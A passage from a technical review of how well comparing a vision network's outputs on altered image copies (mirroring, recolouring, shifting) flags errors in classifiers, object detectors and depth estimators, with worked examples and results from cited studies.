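Redefining the score improved it only slightly. Choosing the weight α on separate data left the AUROC unchanged to three decimal places. Rescaling the deviation to span 0 to 1 raised the AUROC from 0.819 to 0.833. Measuring the change in the whole set of class probabilities, which detects a switch between classes even when confidence stays the same, gave 0.828. Both values are well below 0.876.

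As Kalita and Singh increased the strength of all six image changes through five levels, the consistency score's AUROC fell from 0.903 to 0.755. The AUROC of softmax confidence stayed at 0.920 because it doesn't use the altered copies.

Most of the test images were between 28 and 150 pixels wide and showed one main subject, so the exact figures may not apply to a road camera. The proof still applies, since it assumes nothing about the network or the image. Whether right and wrong predictions move differently at the same margin still has to be measured for each new classifier, and a few hundred labelled errors would be enough for a first estimate.

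### Predicting from one run that no label will flip

The margin largely determines which labels flip, so a single run can often show that none of the six changes would flip a label. Kalita and Singh turn the inequality into a certificate of this using conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from past examples so that a stated error rate holds for new ones.

1. Collect calibration images, 1,000 in their tests. These need no labels.
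2. Run the network on each image and its six copies, and record √2 times the length of the largest change in the logits.
3. Sort these values. For an error rate β of 5%, the threshold is the 951st smallest of the 1,000.
4. Run the network once on each new image, and certify the image if its logit margin is above the threshold.

The inequality implies that if one of the changes flips a certified label, the image's value is at least as large as its margin, and therefore above the threshold. An image from the same source as the calibration images has at most a 5% chance of having a value above the threshold. So the probability that an image is certified and one of the changes flips its label is at most 5%.

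The guarantee held in all 84 runs by a wide margin. At the 5% setting, the certificate covered 23% of images on average, and about 2 images in 10,000 were certified but changed label. The certificate is cautious because it allows for the logits moving in the worst direction, while most changes move them in a less harmful direction.

The certificate covered 63.5% of STL-10 images for the transformers but only 1.2% of CIFAR-10 images for the convolutional networks. The guarantee limits the share of all images that are both certified and flipped, so the flip rate among certified images alone can be higher than β. When only 1.2% of images are certified, the guarantee is empty, because the 5% limit would hold even if every certified label flipped.

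The guarantee also covers only the listed changes at the listed strengths. It depends on new images coming from the same source as the calibration images, so a threshold set on daylight images has no guarantee at night.

The certificate shows that a label is stable, not that it is correct. At the 5% setting, 98.9% of certified labels were right, compared with 82.6% of the others. This makes the certificate a useful filter, but it is only a threshold on the logit margin, and any similar threshold would select the same kind of image. Almost none of the 1.1% of certified labels that were wrong would have flipped under any of the six changes.

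A designer who still wants the full check could save time by making altered copies only of images that fail certification. If 63.5% of images are certified, the average falls from 7 runs per image to about 3.2, but if only 1.2% are certified, it stays close to 7.

### Averaging the views instead of comparing them

For the 14 networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, Kalita and Singh beat softmax confidence by averaging the predictions over mirrored and slightly shifted copies and using the confidence of the average as the score. Its AUROC was 0.939, against 0.920 for softmax confidence from a single run and 0.904 for the consistency score. Every score that measured disagreement, including two based on the networks' internal signals, did worse than single-run confidence.

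The two scores were computed from different copies, so some of the advantage could come from mirroring and shifting being better changes than blurring or compressing. A further test on 13 networks used the same copies for both scores. Averaged confidence reached 0.865, while agreement between the labels reached only 0.742. However, softmax confidence from a single run also reached 0.865, so the extra runs needed for averaging brought no improvement in this test.

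Kalita and Singh's explanation is that averaging can give a better estimate of the class probabilities, while agreement is a second, noisier measurement of what the first run already showed. The definitions suggest a more specific reason: disagreement does not account for direction. For example, a network might label two images "pedestrian", each with a probability of 0.70.

| | Three altered copies | Label stability | Confidence deviation | Consistency score | Average of all four views |
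|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.775 |
| Image B | 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.625 |

The copies make "pedestrian" look more likely for image A and less likely for image B. The average reflects this, but the consistency score is the same for both images because it penalises a rise in confidence as much as a fall. The average's sensitivity to direction would also explain how averaging could help even though the length of the change in the logits, which ignores direction, separated correct predictions from wrong ones no better than chance.

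In *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*, Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2021) averaged predictions over 30 versions of each image, made by combining mirroring, cropping and slight enlargement. Averaging nearly always improved overall accuracy, but for ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a little over a third of the labels it changed ended up wrong.

Many of these mistakes came from the crops, which favour small or off-centre objects. The prediction for a picture labelled "palace" became "dome" because several crops showed mostly the dome. Enlargement made the network confuse similar animals. It mistook an Egyptian cat for a tabby when the fur filled the frame, and leatherback turtles became harder to distinguish from terrapins, which differ from them partly in size. Both cropping and enlargement can remove the detail that decides the label, even when the change looks small. Shanmugam and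 colleagues therefore used labelled images to learn a separate weight for each alteration, which improved accuracy by up to 2.5 percentage points.

Suppose a monitor raised an alarm whenever the averaged label differed from the original. By these figures, nearly two thirds of its alarms for that network would have been correct, because the original label must have been wrong if averaging changed it to the right one. The monitor would still have missed every wrong label that averaging left unchanged, and a threshold on confidence might have worked as well.

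Shanmugam, Lu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction* that averaging also improves parts of a prediction that comparing labels leaves out. They used classifiers that return a set of possible classes, chosen to contain the right one with a stated probability. For a 99% guarantee on ImageNet, averaging over simple crops and mirrored copies reduced the mean set size from 37.8 classes to 31.7.

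The sets shrank because averaging tended to move the true class up the ranking, for example from 200th place to 100th, even when the network gave it a low probability. A check that compares only the top-ranked labels would not detect this change. The researchers also learned weights for a wider range of alterations. Blurring, shearing and reduced sharpness consistently received a weight of zero, because those copies added no useful information about the right answer beyond what the other copies provided.

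Averaging fails when the network misclassifies too many of the altered copies, as in Medeiros's tests on tiny medical images. The choice of alteration affected accuracy much more than whether the outputs were combined by plain average, majority vote or confidence-weighted average. On images of blood cells, ResNet-18 was 95.7% accurate without copies. Averaging over copies with altered brightness, contrast and sharpness lowered this to 90.1%, and averaging over flips, rotations and crops lowered it to 88.1%.

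Keeping the original image in the average helped most when there were few altered copies. Replacing a blood-cell image with one altered copy lowered accuracy by 21.1 percentage points, but averaging the copy with the original lowered it by only 2.6. With ten or more copies, most of this benefit disappeared because the original was a small part of the average.

### Larger tests on medical images

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2023) compared many confidence scores for image classifiers across several kinds of failure and found that softmax confidence performed best overall. Two 2026 studies from medical imaging, where a doubtful prediction can go to a doctor, include scores based on altered copies of an image.

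In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a convolutional network and a transformer on chest X-rays from one American hospital. They tested both networks on X-rays from that hospital, a second American hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. The networks checked for 12 findings, such as an enlarged heart, and 47% to 66% of the findings they reported were wrong.

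Each network processed the X-ray and its mirror image, giving two probabilities. One score was the distance between their average and the threshold for reporting a finding. The other, disagreement, was the difference between them. The score from the average was better at identifying false findings in five of the six combinations of network and site, with AUROCs from 0.646 to 0.685. In the sixth, disagreement was slightly better, at 0.616 against 0.607.

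Both networks' training data included mirrored X-rays, which probably made disagreement a less effective score. Even with the better score, keeping the highest-scoring half of the reported findings lowered the share of false ones by only 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the network and site.

The spread of predictions across altered copies of an image worked better in some parts of a much larger retinal benchmark. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues (2026) assembled more than 242,000 retinal photographs to test classifiers for three eye diseases. For each image, they averaged the predictions over 20 randomly altered copies and used the standard deviation of the probabilities to measure uncertainty.

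The table compares scores by the area under the risk–coverage curve. This is the average of the error rates among the most trusted prediction, the two most trusted, and so on down to the full list. A lower area is better. The first figure in each cell is for softmax confidence from one run, and the second is for spread over the 20 copies.

| Disease | General-purpose network | Network trained on retinal images | General-purpose network, different training loss |
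|---|---|---|---|
| Macular degeneration | 0.126 / 0.052 | 0.162 / 0.072 | 0.122 / 0.132 |
| Glaucoma | 0.078 / 0.042 | 0.055 / 0.053 | 0.072 / 0.116 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 0.167 / 0.184 | 0.153 / 0.236 | 0.163 / 0.267 |

Spread was clearly better in three of the nine cases, about equal in one and worse in five. The gains in those three cases were large. For macular degeneration with the general-purpose network, a clinic that accepted a 5% error rate could have left 57% of images to the network by using spread, compared with 5% by using softmax confidence.

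Not all of that can be credited to disagreement, because the 20 copies changed the predictions as well as the score. Softmax confidence ranked the predictions from a single run, whereas spread ranked the averaged predictions, and a set of predictions with fewer errors gets a lower figure however it is ranked. For the retinal network and macular degeneration, averaging reduced the mean squared error of the probabilities from 0.172 to 0.118, even though the averaged probabilities separated diseased eyes from healthy ones less well. Ranking the averaged predictions by their own confidence would show how much the spread contributed, but the benchmark doesn't include that comparison for altered copies.

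Jebeli and colleagues tested a different source of variety by training five separate output layers on top of each network and averaging their predictions. They ranked the averages in two ways, by the standard deviation across the five layers and by the entropy of the average, which is low when one class clearly dominates. In all nine cases, the standard deviation did worse than softmax confidence from a single run. The entropy did better than the standard deviation every time and stayed within 0.02 of softmax confidence.

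## Comparing an object detector's boxes under image changes

A classifier returns one label per image, so two runs are easy to compare. An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score, and the list can grow or shrink when the image changes slightly. Comparing two lists therefore requires first matching the boxes that show the same object. This may be more useful than comparing labels, where six extra runs gave almost no information beyond softmax confidence on ordinary images. A missed pedestrian may have no confidence score, so a box around them in a second view would be new information.

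### Matching the boxes

Suppose two pedestrians stand close together. In the original image, the detector draws boxes that start at pixels 100 and 119. In a slightly darker copy, they start at 110 and 132. All four boxes are 50 pixels wide and equally tall, which gives these IoUs:

| | Copy, box at 110 | Copy, box at 132 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, box at 100 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Original, box at 119 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

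Matching the most similar boxes first would pair the box at 119 with the one at 110. The remaining boxes, at 100 and 132, have an IoU of 0.22, which is below the usual threshold of 0.5, so one person would seem to have vanished and another to have appeared. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for pairing items from two lists, instead chooses the pairing with the largest total overlap. Here it pairs 100 with 110 and 119 with 132, and both pairs pass the threshold.

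With a fixed IoU threshold, the same amount of jitter produces more alarms about small objects, such as distant pedestrians, than about large ones, such as nearby cars. If a box moves sideways by 4 pixels, a car 60 pixels wide keeps an IoU of 0.88, but a pedestrian 10 pixels wide drops to 0.43 and counts as unmatched.

If a box in one view has no match in the other, the detector may have missed the object in the other view, or the box may be a false detection. An object missed in both views has no row or column in the table.

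### Misses that come and go

Detectors can miss different objects in nearly identical images. *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Tung, Goel and colleagues, 2022) shows two video frames of the same four people, taken 0.03 seconds apart. The detector Mask R-CNN found three people in each frame, but it missed a woman in the first and a man in the second. Comparing only the number of boxes would have shown no difference, whereas matching the boxes between frames would have left one unmatched in each.

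Tung and colleagues measured how often a detector finds a person in one video frame but misses them in a neighbouring one. Of the people visible in both frames, they calculated the share that the detector either found in both or missed in both. For four detectors on 11 videos, this share ranged from 83.2% to 97.1%, so about 3% to 17% of people were found in only one of the two frames, depending on the detector and video. These view-dependent errors arose from changes as small as sensor noise and slight movement. The calculation used labels that identify each person, so it shows the errors a check could expose if it matched people between frames perfectly. A detector that finds nobody in either frame would score 100%.

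Tung and colleagues treat inconsistency as a defect, partly because engineers can investigate a detector more easily if it always misses the same 5% of objects. That is true in testing, where labels reveal the missed objects, but during use those misses are shared errors, which comparing the images doesn't reveal. Consistency and accuracy can also move in opposite directions. Brightening the frames made all four detectors more consistent but three of them less accurate, although every change was below one percentage point.

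### How close the detector came to finding the object

Whether a second view recovers a missed object depends on the stage at which the detector lost it. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) traces missed objects through the stages of two common types of detector. The detector first proposes many candidate regions. It then adjusts their edges, scores each one for every class, and discards those with low scores. The last stage, non-maximum suppression, removes duplicates by keeping only the highest-scoring box where several of one class overlap heavily.

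An object can disappear at each stage:

- No candidate covers it.
- The adjustment moves a well-placed box off it.
- The detector gives it the wrong class.
- The detector scores every candidate on it as background.
- A badly placed box with a higher score suppresses the well-placed one.

A small image change can plausibly lead the detector to report an object it narrowly missed, such as a pedestrian scored at 0.24 when the threshold is 0.25. This is less likely if the detector had no candidate box for the object.

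Studies disagree about which situation is more common. *SparseVoxelDet* (2026) describes a detector that finds drones with an event camera, a sensor that records changes in brightness instead of whole frames. Of the 15,215 objects the detector missed, 68% had a box that scored too low, 22% had a box that was too badly placed, 9% had a box that suppression removed, and 2% had no overlapping box.

Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, got a different result with five detectors and everyday photographs. They cut one object out of each photograph, filled the hole with matching background, and put the object back rotated, resized or moved. Rotation raised the number of misses among these objects by 94% on average, and shrinking raised it by 106%. False boxes rose by only 6% with rotation and fell by 18% with shrinking. The detections mostly disappeared instead of turning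 into wrong ones, which they attribute mainly to the detectors producing no candidate box for the object, rather than giving a candidate a low score.

The two results are compatible because the first covers one detector's ordinary misses on a narrow task, while the second covers misses caused by showing familiar objects in unfamiliar ways. Small image changes may therefore help with ordinary near misses but do little for cases like a cyclist lying on the road. Miller and colleagues also found that the causes of misses differ considerably between benchmark photographs and images from robots, so neither set of figures necessarily holds for a road camera.

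If most missed objects already have a low-scoring box, a second view isn't needed to find them. Lowering the confidence threshold reveals them in a single run, along with many false boxes. The check would then have to separate the boxes on real objects from the false ones, which may be possible because both can be scored. An object with no box can't be scored this way. For this reason, *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026), which estimates the probability that each reported box is wrong, leaves missed objects out of its calculation and counts them separately.

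### The Cumulative Consensus Score

The Cumulative Consensus Score (CCS), a method from 2025, turns agreement between boxes into one number per image.

1. Make nine copies of the image with small random changes, such as a brightness factor between 0.9 and 1.1, weak noise, light blur or a slight colour shift.
2. Run the detector on every copy.
3. For each pair of copies, calculate the IoU of every box in one with every box in the other. Discard values below 0.5 and match the remaining boxes.
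4. Add up the IoUs of the matched boxes and divide by the number of boxes.
5. Average the results over all pairs of copies.

The changes leave every object in place, so the boxes need no output mapping.

This example of the calculation uses three copies instead of nine. In each copy, the detector draws one box around a car and one around a pedestrian, but it places the pedestrian's box badly in the third.

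| Pair of copies | IoU of the car boxes | IoU of the pedestrian boxes | Result for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.90 | 0.70 | (0.90 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.80 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.88 | 0.40, discarded | 0.88 / 2 = 0.44 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.92 | 0.45, discarded | 0.92 / 2 = 0.46 |

The score is the average of the three results, 0.57. The next table shows how the score changes if the detector makes an additional or different error in all three copies.

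| What happens in every copy | Score |
|---|---|
| The detector finds the car and the pedestrian, as above | 0.57 |
| It also misses a cyclist | 0.57 |
| It also reports a reflection in a shop window as a pedestrian, with IoUs of 0.95 | 0.69 |
| It finds the car but misses the pedestrian | 0.90 |

The sum leaves out the missed cyclist, while the false pedestrian raises the score because its boxes agree almost perfectly. The last row is the most worrying, because the score rises from 0.57 to 0.90 when the detector stops finding the pedestrian completely. An alarm triggered by low scores would go off when the detector finds the pedestrian inconsistently, but not when it misses the pedestrian altogether.

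CCS's developers tested whether it can tell which of two detectors did better on an image. They used 1,000 labelled images from KITTI, a collection of driving scenes, and compared CCS with the F1 score, which combines the share of reported boxes that are right with the share of real objects found. They set aside 870 images because the two detectors had nearly equal F1 scores or nearly equal consensus scores. On 124 of the remaining 130 images, or 95%, the detector with the higher CCS also had the higher F1 score. These 124 images split 65 to 59 between the detectors, so always naming the same one would have been right only about half the time.

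Identifying which images were near-ties in F1 requires labels, which a car on the road doesn't have. A monitor therefore could not tell which images the 95% figure applies to.

The developers repeated the test with three other pairs of detectors, and CCS agreed with F1 91%, 89% and 73% of the time. The 73% was for a detector trained for one pass over its data and a similar one trained for 50 passes over a larger set, which looks like the easiest pair to separate. CCS was higher for the wrong detector on 58 of 217 images. A barely trained detector may repeat its mistakes consistently enough to score well, but the published results don't break down those 58 cases.

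The developers also tried three simpler signals on the original pair of detectors.

| Signal | Images kept | Agreement with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 130 | 95% |
| Average overlap between copies, without matching the boxes | 100 | 56% |
| Average confidence of the boxes | 74 | 55% |
| Steadiness of the number of boxes | 95 | 46% |

The second row suggests that most of the method's success depends on careful matching. The comparison with confidence is less informative, because an image counted only if the two detectors' average confidences differed by more than about 1.00, the full range of a confidence score. Such a gap can hardly arise unless one detector reports nothing. Average confidence is also a poor measure for this task, because detectors trained differently may use quite different ranges of scores.

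Ranking two detectors on the same image is easier than catching one detector's errors, because anything that makes boxes in that scene hard to align, such as many small objects, affects both scores and largely cancels out. A monitor has to compare one detector's scores from different scenes with a fixed threshold. An image of ten distant pedestrians, all detected correctly, could score lower than an image in which the detector finds a large car but misses the child next to it. A fair test would report how well CCS separates a single detector's images with errors from those without, ideally compared with how well the detector's own confidence does. The developers report no such test, so the evidence supports using CCS to choose between detectors but not to raise alarms.

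CCS is also slow. Each run took 26 to 33 milliseconds on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, and nine runs in sequence took about 265 milliseconds. Matching the boxes added only about 4 milliseconds. At ten frames a second, two more frames would arrive before the check on the first finished.

### Recolouring one object at a time

A score for the whole image can't show which box is unreliable. *ObjectTransforms for Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction in Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sahu, Sural and colleagues, 2025) gives each box its own score. The method changes the hue, saturation or brightness of only the detected object and reruns the detector. It repeats this with several colour changes and measures how much the box's confidence and position vary. The box's uncertainty is a weighted sum of the two variances, and the method removes boxes whose uncertainty is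 above a threshold.

Recolouring a single object changes its contrast with its surroundings, so it is a different test from darkening the whole image. In tests on 1,484 street images, false boxes changed more than correct ones. The variance of their confidence was 4 times as high on average, and the variance of their height was 11 times as high.

The filter is most useful with a low confidence threshold. In one night-time example, the detector missed a pedestrian and a car at a threshold of 0.1. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 recovered both but added false boxes, which the filter then removed. The table shows the effect over the whole test set.

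| Confidence threshold | Uncertainty filter | Correct boxes | False boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | None | 3,349 | 938 |
| 0.25 | Strict | 3,186 | 640 |
| 0.01 | None | 4,818 | 1,864 |
| 0.01 | Strict | 3,719 | 685 |
| 0.01 | Looser | 4,156 | 908 |

The first and last rows show that recolouring gave 807 more correct boxes than confidence alone, for roughly the same number of false ones. Raising the plain threshold slightly above 0.25 would also reduce the false boxes to 908, but it could not add correct ones. Unlike the label checks on ordinary images, the extra runs therefore supplied information that confidence from a single run lacked.

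Some of the gain may not carry over to new data, because Sahu and colleagues chose the weights for the two variances using the test images. They also didn't try averaging each box's confidence over the recoloured copies, which worked better for classifiers than measuring disagreement did. The method also can't recover an object without a box. It never recolours a pedestrian whose score is below 0.01 in the original image.

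Sahu and colleagues also trained the detector on recoloured objects, which raised its accuracy but probably makes recolouring a weaker check. The complete method processed five frames a second with a large detector on a data-centre graphics card.

### Measuring the spread of a box across altered copies

Magalhães (2022), in *Aleatoric Uncertainty with Test-Time Augmentation for Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, altered the whole image but still scored each box separately. He ran a small detector on ten versions of each driving scene, which differed in contrast, brightness, shadows or blur. He pooled all the boxes, picked the final ones by non-maximum suppression, and grouped the others around them by class and IoU. He then measured each group's uncertainty in two ways, by how evenly the average class scores were spread over the possible classes and by how widely the boxes were scattered.

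Magalhães reports the lowest error any single threshold achieves in separating correct boxes from false ones, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 means no separation. The error was 0.354 using class uncertainty and 0.475 using the scatter of the boxes, so how far a box moved between copies was almost useless for judging whether it was correct.

The best result for class uncertainty ignored how much the ten copies disagreed, so it supports comparison less than it appears to. Magalhães obtained it by setting the IoU for joining a group to 1, which in practice keeps only the final box, the strongest across the copies, and discards the others. Grouping the overlapping candidates from a single run on the original image gave an error of 0.367, so ten runs lowered the error by only 0.013. Magalhães gives no uncertainty figure for the plain detector's own class scores, the alternative that would take the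 least computation.

Position was nearly useless here, which is surprising given how much the box variances differed between false and correct boxes in Sahu and colleagues' tests. Averaging may explain part of the discrepancy. A few false boxes that move a lot can raise the average variance elevenfold while most false boxes stay as steady as correct ones, and then no threshold separates the two groups well. The way boxes are grouped may also matter. Magalhães got his best position result by joining boxes with an IoU as low as 0.15, and at that level a group can include boxes from a neighbouring object.

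### Agreement within a single run

In *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*, Yoo, Kwon and colleagues compare each final box with the overlapping candidates that non-maximum suppression removed. The detector already produces these candidates, so the method needs only one run on the unaltered image.

The meaning of agreement depends on confidence. If a final box has a confidence below 0.5, all its suppressed candidates scored even lower. When they cluster tightly around it, the detector is repeatedly placing low-confidence boxes on a spot that probably contains no object. Yoo and colleagues therefore count tight agreement among low-confidence boxes as a sign of error. For high-confidence boxes, they measure the share of surrounding candidates that also have high confidence, and count a larger share as a good sign. Applying the first measure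 to all boxes made their accuracy estimates worse. CCS, by contrast, gives a higher score for agreement at any level of confidence.

They wanted to estimate a detector's mean average precision (mAP), a standard accuracy score from 0 to 100, on a whole set of unlabelled images. They fitted the relationship on altered images from several datasets, then tested it on unaltered images from another. The table gives the typical error of the estimates in mAP points, averaged over four detectors and two ways of altering the images.

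| Method | Cars | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among candidates | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| Stability of boxes when parts of the network are randomly switched off | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Best of four methods based on confidence scores | 7.7 | 6.0 |

For pedestrians, the second method needed an extra run and still did slightly worse than the best confidence method. Agreement among candidates did better than both without an extra run. The two kinds of agreement were almost uncorrelated, and combining them lowered the error for cars in distorted images from 5.7 to 5.0. So instability under a disturbance provides some information that the candidates lack.

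These results don't show that the method could raise an alarm about a single frame. According to the supplement to *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*, the estimates were reliable with more than 150 test images. In a harder test that included the worst tenth of the images, where the true mAP was 1 or 2, the typical error was 10 points. An operator could use the method to notice that a fleet's detectors perform worse in a new city. If a detector produces no candidate boxes for an object, this method can't reveal the miss either.

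### Colour changes or geometric changes

CCS and both methods for scoring single boxes alter only colour, brightness, noise or sharpness, so the boxes from different copies can be compared directly. However, as Khanbayov and Kurban's proof implies, these changes cannot reveal a fixed error in the boxes. A constant sideways offset, which mirroring exposes, is the same in a darker copy, and in a shifted copy once the shift is undone.

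Even tiny shifts can expose other errors, though. In *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, Manfredi and Wang (2020) placed each image on a black background, so that nothing was cropped, in four positions at most one pixel apart horizontally and vertically. They used the labels to choose the best and the worst position for each image. The table shows the resulting average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

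| Detector | Unshifted | Worst positions | Best positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 56.7 | 53.9 | 59.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 59.0 | 55.7 | 62.1 |
| CenterNet | 53.0 | 49.2 | 57.3 |

In a smaller test on 100 images, shifts of up to 15 pixels widened RetinaNet's range to between 53.6 and 75.1. Many errors evidently depend on exactly where an object falls on the pixel grid, and a shifted copy can expose them without changing what the image shows. But the unshifted result lies roughly in the middle of each range, so shifts cause about as many errors as they correct. A monitor that compares the two copies should therefore raise about as many false alarms as correct ones.

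Training on shifted images doesn't necessarily remove this sensitivity. CenterNet was the only one of the three trained with random crops, which move objects around the frame, and it had the widest range. Giving CenterNet a much finer grid on which to place its boxes barely narrowed the gap, although Manfredi and Wang had suspected that detectors' coarse grids caused it. Blurring the network's internal signals before each reduction in resolution worked better, cutting Faster R-CNN's gap from 6.4 points to 4.6.

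Rotation is harder to use. If a pedestrian fits in a box 40 pixels wide and 120 high, then after a 10-degree rotation the upright box that contains all four corners is about 60 by 125, with 57% more area. The pedestrian doesn't fill those corners, so a perfect detector would draw a smaller box, and the two boxes would differ even though the detector made no error. Detectors also performed worst under rotation in the *ContextShift* tests, where boxes lost in a rotated copy would alone have caused many false alarms.

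Enlargement was the only change in those tests that helped. It reduced misses by 9% on average, and all five detectors missed fewer objects. Zlotnikov and colleagues enlarged one labelled object at a time, which a monitor can't do for an object it hasn't found. A monitor could instead enlarge overlapping sections of the image and look for boxes that were absent at normal size, but each section would require another run of the detector.

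## Comparing depth, landmark, segmentation and steering outputs under image changes

Depth, landmark, segmentation and steering networks always return an answer, whereas an object detector may return no box for a pedestrian. A depth network gives a distance for every pixel, a landmark network locates points such as the joints of a body or the corners of an eye, a segmentation network gives each pixel a class, and a steering network sets the angle of the wheels. The most common check for all four is mirroring, which involves flipping the image left to right, running the network again, flipping the output back and subtracting it from the original output.

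### Subtracting two depth maps

Let *d*(*x*) be the depth that the network gives pixel *x* in the original image, and *d′*(*x*) the depth it gives the same point in the mirrored image, after flipping that map back. The flip difference is

$$u(x) = |d(x) - d'(x)|$$

If the true depth is *z*, the two errors are *e* = *d* − *z* and *e′* = *d′* − *z*, and the flip difference equals |*e* − *e′*|. The true depth cancels, so the check needs no labels, but any error common to both predictions cancels too.

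Suppose a network makes every distance 20% too long in both images, except that it places a signpost differently in the mirrored copy.

| | True depth | Original | Mirrored, flipped back | Flip difference | Error in the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 10 m | 12 m | 12 m | 0 m | 2 m |
| House wall | 40 m | 48 m | 48 m | 0 m | 8 m |
| Signpost | 20 m | 24 m | 21 m | 3 m | 4 m |

The wall has the largest error, yet its flip difference is zero. The car's flip difference is also zero, and its error matters more because a vehicle that relied on this map would brake too late. The zero differences follow from Khanbayov and Kurban's rule, because stretching every distance by a fifth and then mirroring the map gives the same result as mirroring it first.

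### How well the difference ranks depth errors

*On the uncertainty of self-supervised monocular depth estimation* (Poggi, Aleotti and colleagues, 2020) provides the baseline for this check. It uses Monodepth2, a network that estimates depth from one image and is trained without measured distances. During training, the network uses its depth estimates to reconstruct one image from another, taken either from a neighbouring video frame or from the other camera of a stereo pair. The paper tests the network on driving scenes from KITTI, using laser measurements as the truth.

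To score an uncertainty map, they removed the most uncertain 2% of pixels from each image, computed the average error of the rest, and repeated this with the next 2%, and so on. If the map is informative, the average error falls as pixels are removed. Removing the pixels with the largest true errors first gives the ideal curve, which falls as fast as possible, and removing pixels at random gives a flat line. The area between the flat line and the map's curve is the gain from using the map, and the area between the map's curve and the ideal curve is the further gain a perfect map would give.

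For the video-trained network, with errors measured as a fraction of the true distance, the flip difference gained 0.012 and fell short by 0.044. It therefore achieved 21% of the possible gain of 0.056. The table gives the corresponding percentages for other methods, calculated from Poggi and colleagues' figures.

| Source of the uncertainty map | Runs per image | Trained on video | Trained on stereo pairs |
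|---|---|---|---|
| Flip difference | 2 | 21% | 36% |
| Spread over eight separately trained networks | 8 | 2% | 51% |
| One network with random parts switched off (dropout) | 8 | 0% | Worse than random |
| Network trained to predict its own uncertainty | 1 | 34% | 62% |
| The same, learning from a first network's depth maps | 1 | 46% | 61% |

Learned uncertainty scored best in both columns and needs only one run, but it requires retraining the network. Among the methods here that work on an already trained network, only the flip difference did better than chance under both kinds of training.

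Poggi and colleagues suspect that unknown scale caused the ensemble's drop from 51% to 2%. Video alone does not reveal whether a scene is large and far away or small and close, so a network trained on it learns an arbitrary scale. Eight networks with eight scales would disagree even if each had the shape of the scene right. The flip difference avoids this noise because it compares two runs of one network, which use the same scale. For the same reason, it cannot detect an error in that scale.

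Poggi and colleagues rescaled the video-trained network's depth maps to fit the measured distances before computing the errors. This is normal practice for such networks, but it favoured the flip difference because it removed errors in overall scale, which mirroring is least able to reveal. A car has no measured distances to use for this rescaling.

Averaging the two maps also made the depth estimates slightly more accurate, as it often does for class labels. The root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes, fell from 3.94 to 3.84 metres for the video-trained network and from 3.94 to 3.78 for the stereo-trained one.

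### Using the mirrored map as a reference

In *Revisiting Gradient-based Uncertainty for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Hornauer, El-Ghoussani and Belagiannis (2025) use the same two depth maps but do more than subtract one from the other.

1. Square the difference between the maps at each pixel and treat the result as a training loss, as if the flipped-back map were the truth.
2. Leave the weights alone, and compute instead how strongly the loss depends on each internal signal in one of the network's later layers. These values are the gradients.
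3. At each location keep the largest gradient, enlarge the result to the size of the image and rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

The table compares this score with others on MonoViT, a transformer that estimates depth, and on a version of Monodepth2 trained on indoor scenes with measured distances. The figures are again shares of the possible gain, computed from the areas that Hornauer and colleagues report.

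| Source of the uncertainty map | MonoViT, video | MonoViT, stereo | Monodepth2, indoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip difference | 16% | 29% | 20% |
| Gradients from the mirrored reference | 44% | 45% | 29% |
| Eight separately trained networks | Worse than random | 26% | 31% |
| Learned uncertainty | 29% | 57% | 34% |
| Variance over the original and four altered copies | Worse than random | Worse than random | 27% |

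The gradients beat the plain flip difference in every case, and for the video-trained network they beat every other method. Measured by root mean square error, the gradients score 78% and the flip difference 9% for MonoViT trained on video. Indoors, where the network had learned from measured distances, the gap narrows to 32% against 26%, and both the ensemble (49%) and learned uncertainty (57%) do better than the gradients.

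It is doubtful that all of this gain comes from comparing views. By the chain rule, the gradient at a pixel is the product of two factors:

$$\frac{\partial (d-d')^2}{\partial a} = 2\,(d-d')\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial a}$$

where *a* is an internal signal. The first factor is the disagreement. The second is the sensitivity of the depth to that signal, which one run on the original image already determines. When Hornauer and colleagues replaced the mirrored copy with a greyscale one, the score for the video-trained Monodepth2 stayed at 50% of the possible gain. Added noise gave 50% too. Three such different alterations would hardly have tied if the disagreement did most of the work, so sensitivity probably accounts for much of the improvement.

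The reference matters when it is good enough. On the indoor images, using the true depth as the reference raised the share from 29% to 77%. That 48-point gap is a fair measure of how poorly a network's second answer substitutes for the truth.

More alterations did not help the simpler method either. The variance in the last row comes from flipping, greyscale, rotation and noise together, and on driving scenes it did worse than flipping alone. Rotation is a likely cause, since the four alterations beat flipping alone only on the indoor network, which had seen rotated images in training.

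On Monodepth2, a plain run took 5.9 milliseconds, the flip difference 11.8, the gradient score 18.8 and the ensemble 47.1. On MonoViT, which is slower, the gradient score took 109 milliseconds, just too long to process ten frames a second.

Neither study tested an alarm for bad depth maps. Both sorted the pixels within each image, so the results show which parts of a depth map to distrust, but not whether the map as a whole is bad. The gradient score in its published form can't be used to judge a whole map, because the third step rescales the values so that every image has a pixel with an uncertainty of 1, even an image with almost no errors. The plain flip difference is in metres, so the same threshold could be used across images, though a scene full of distant objects would tend to exceed it.

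### Flip agreement as a confidence map

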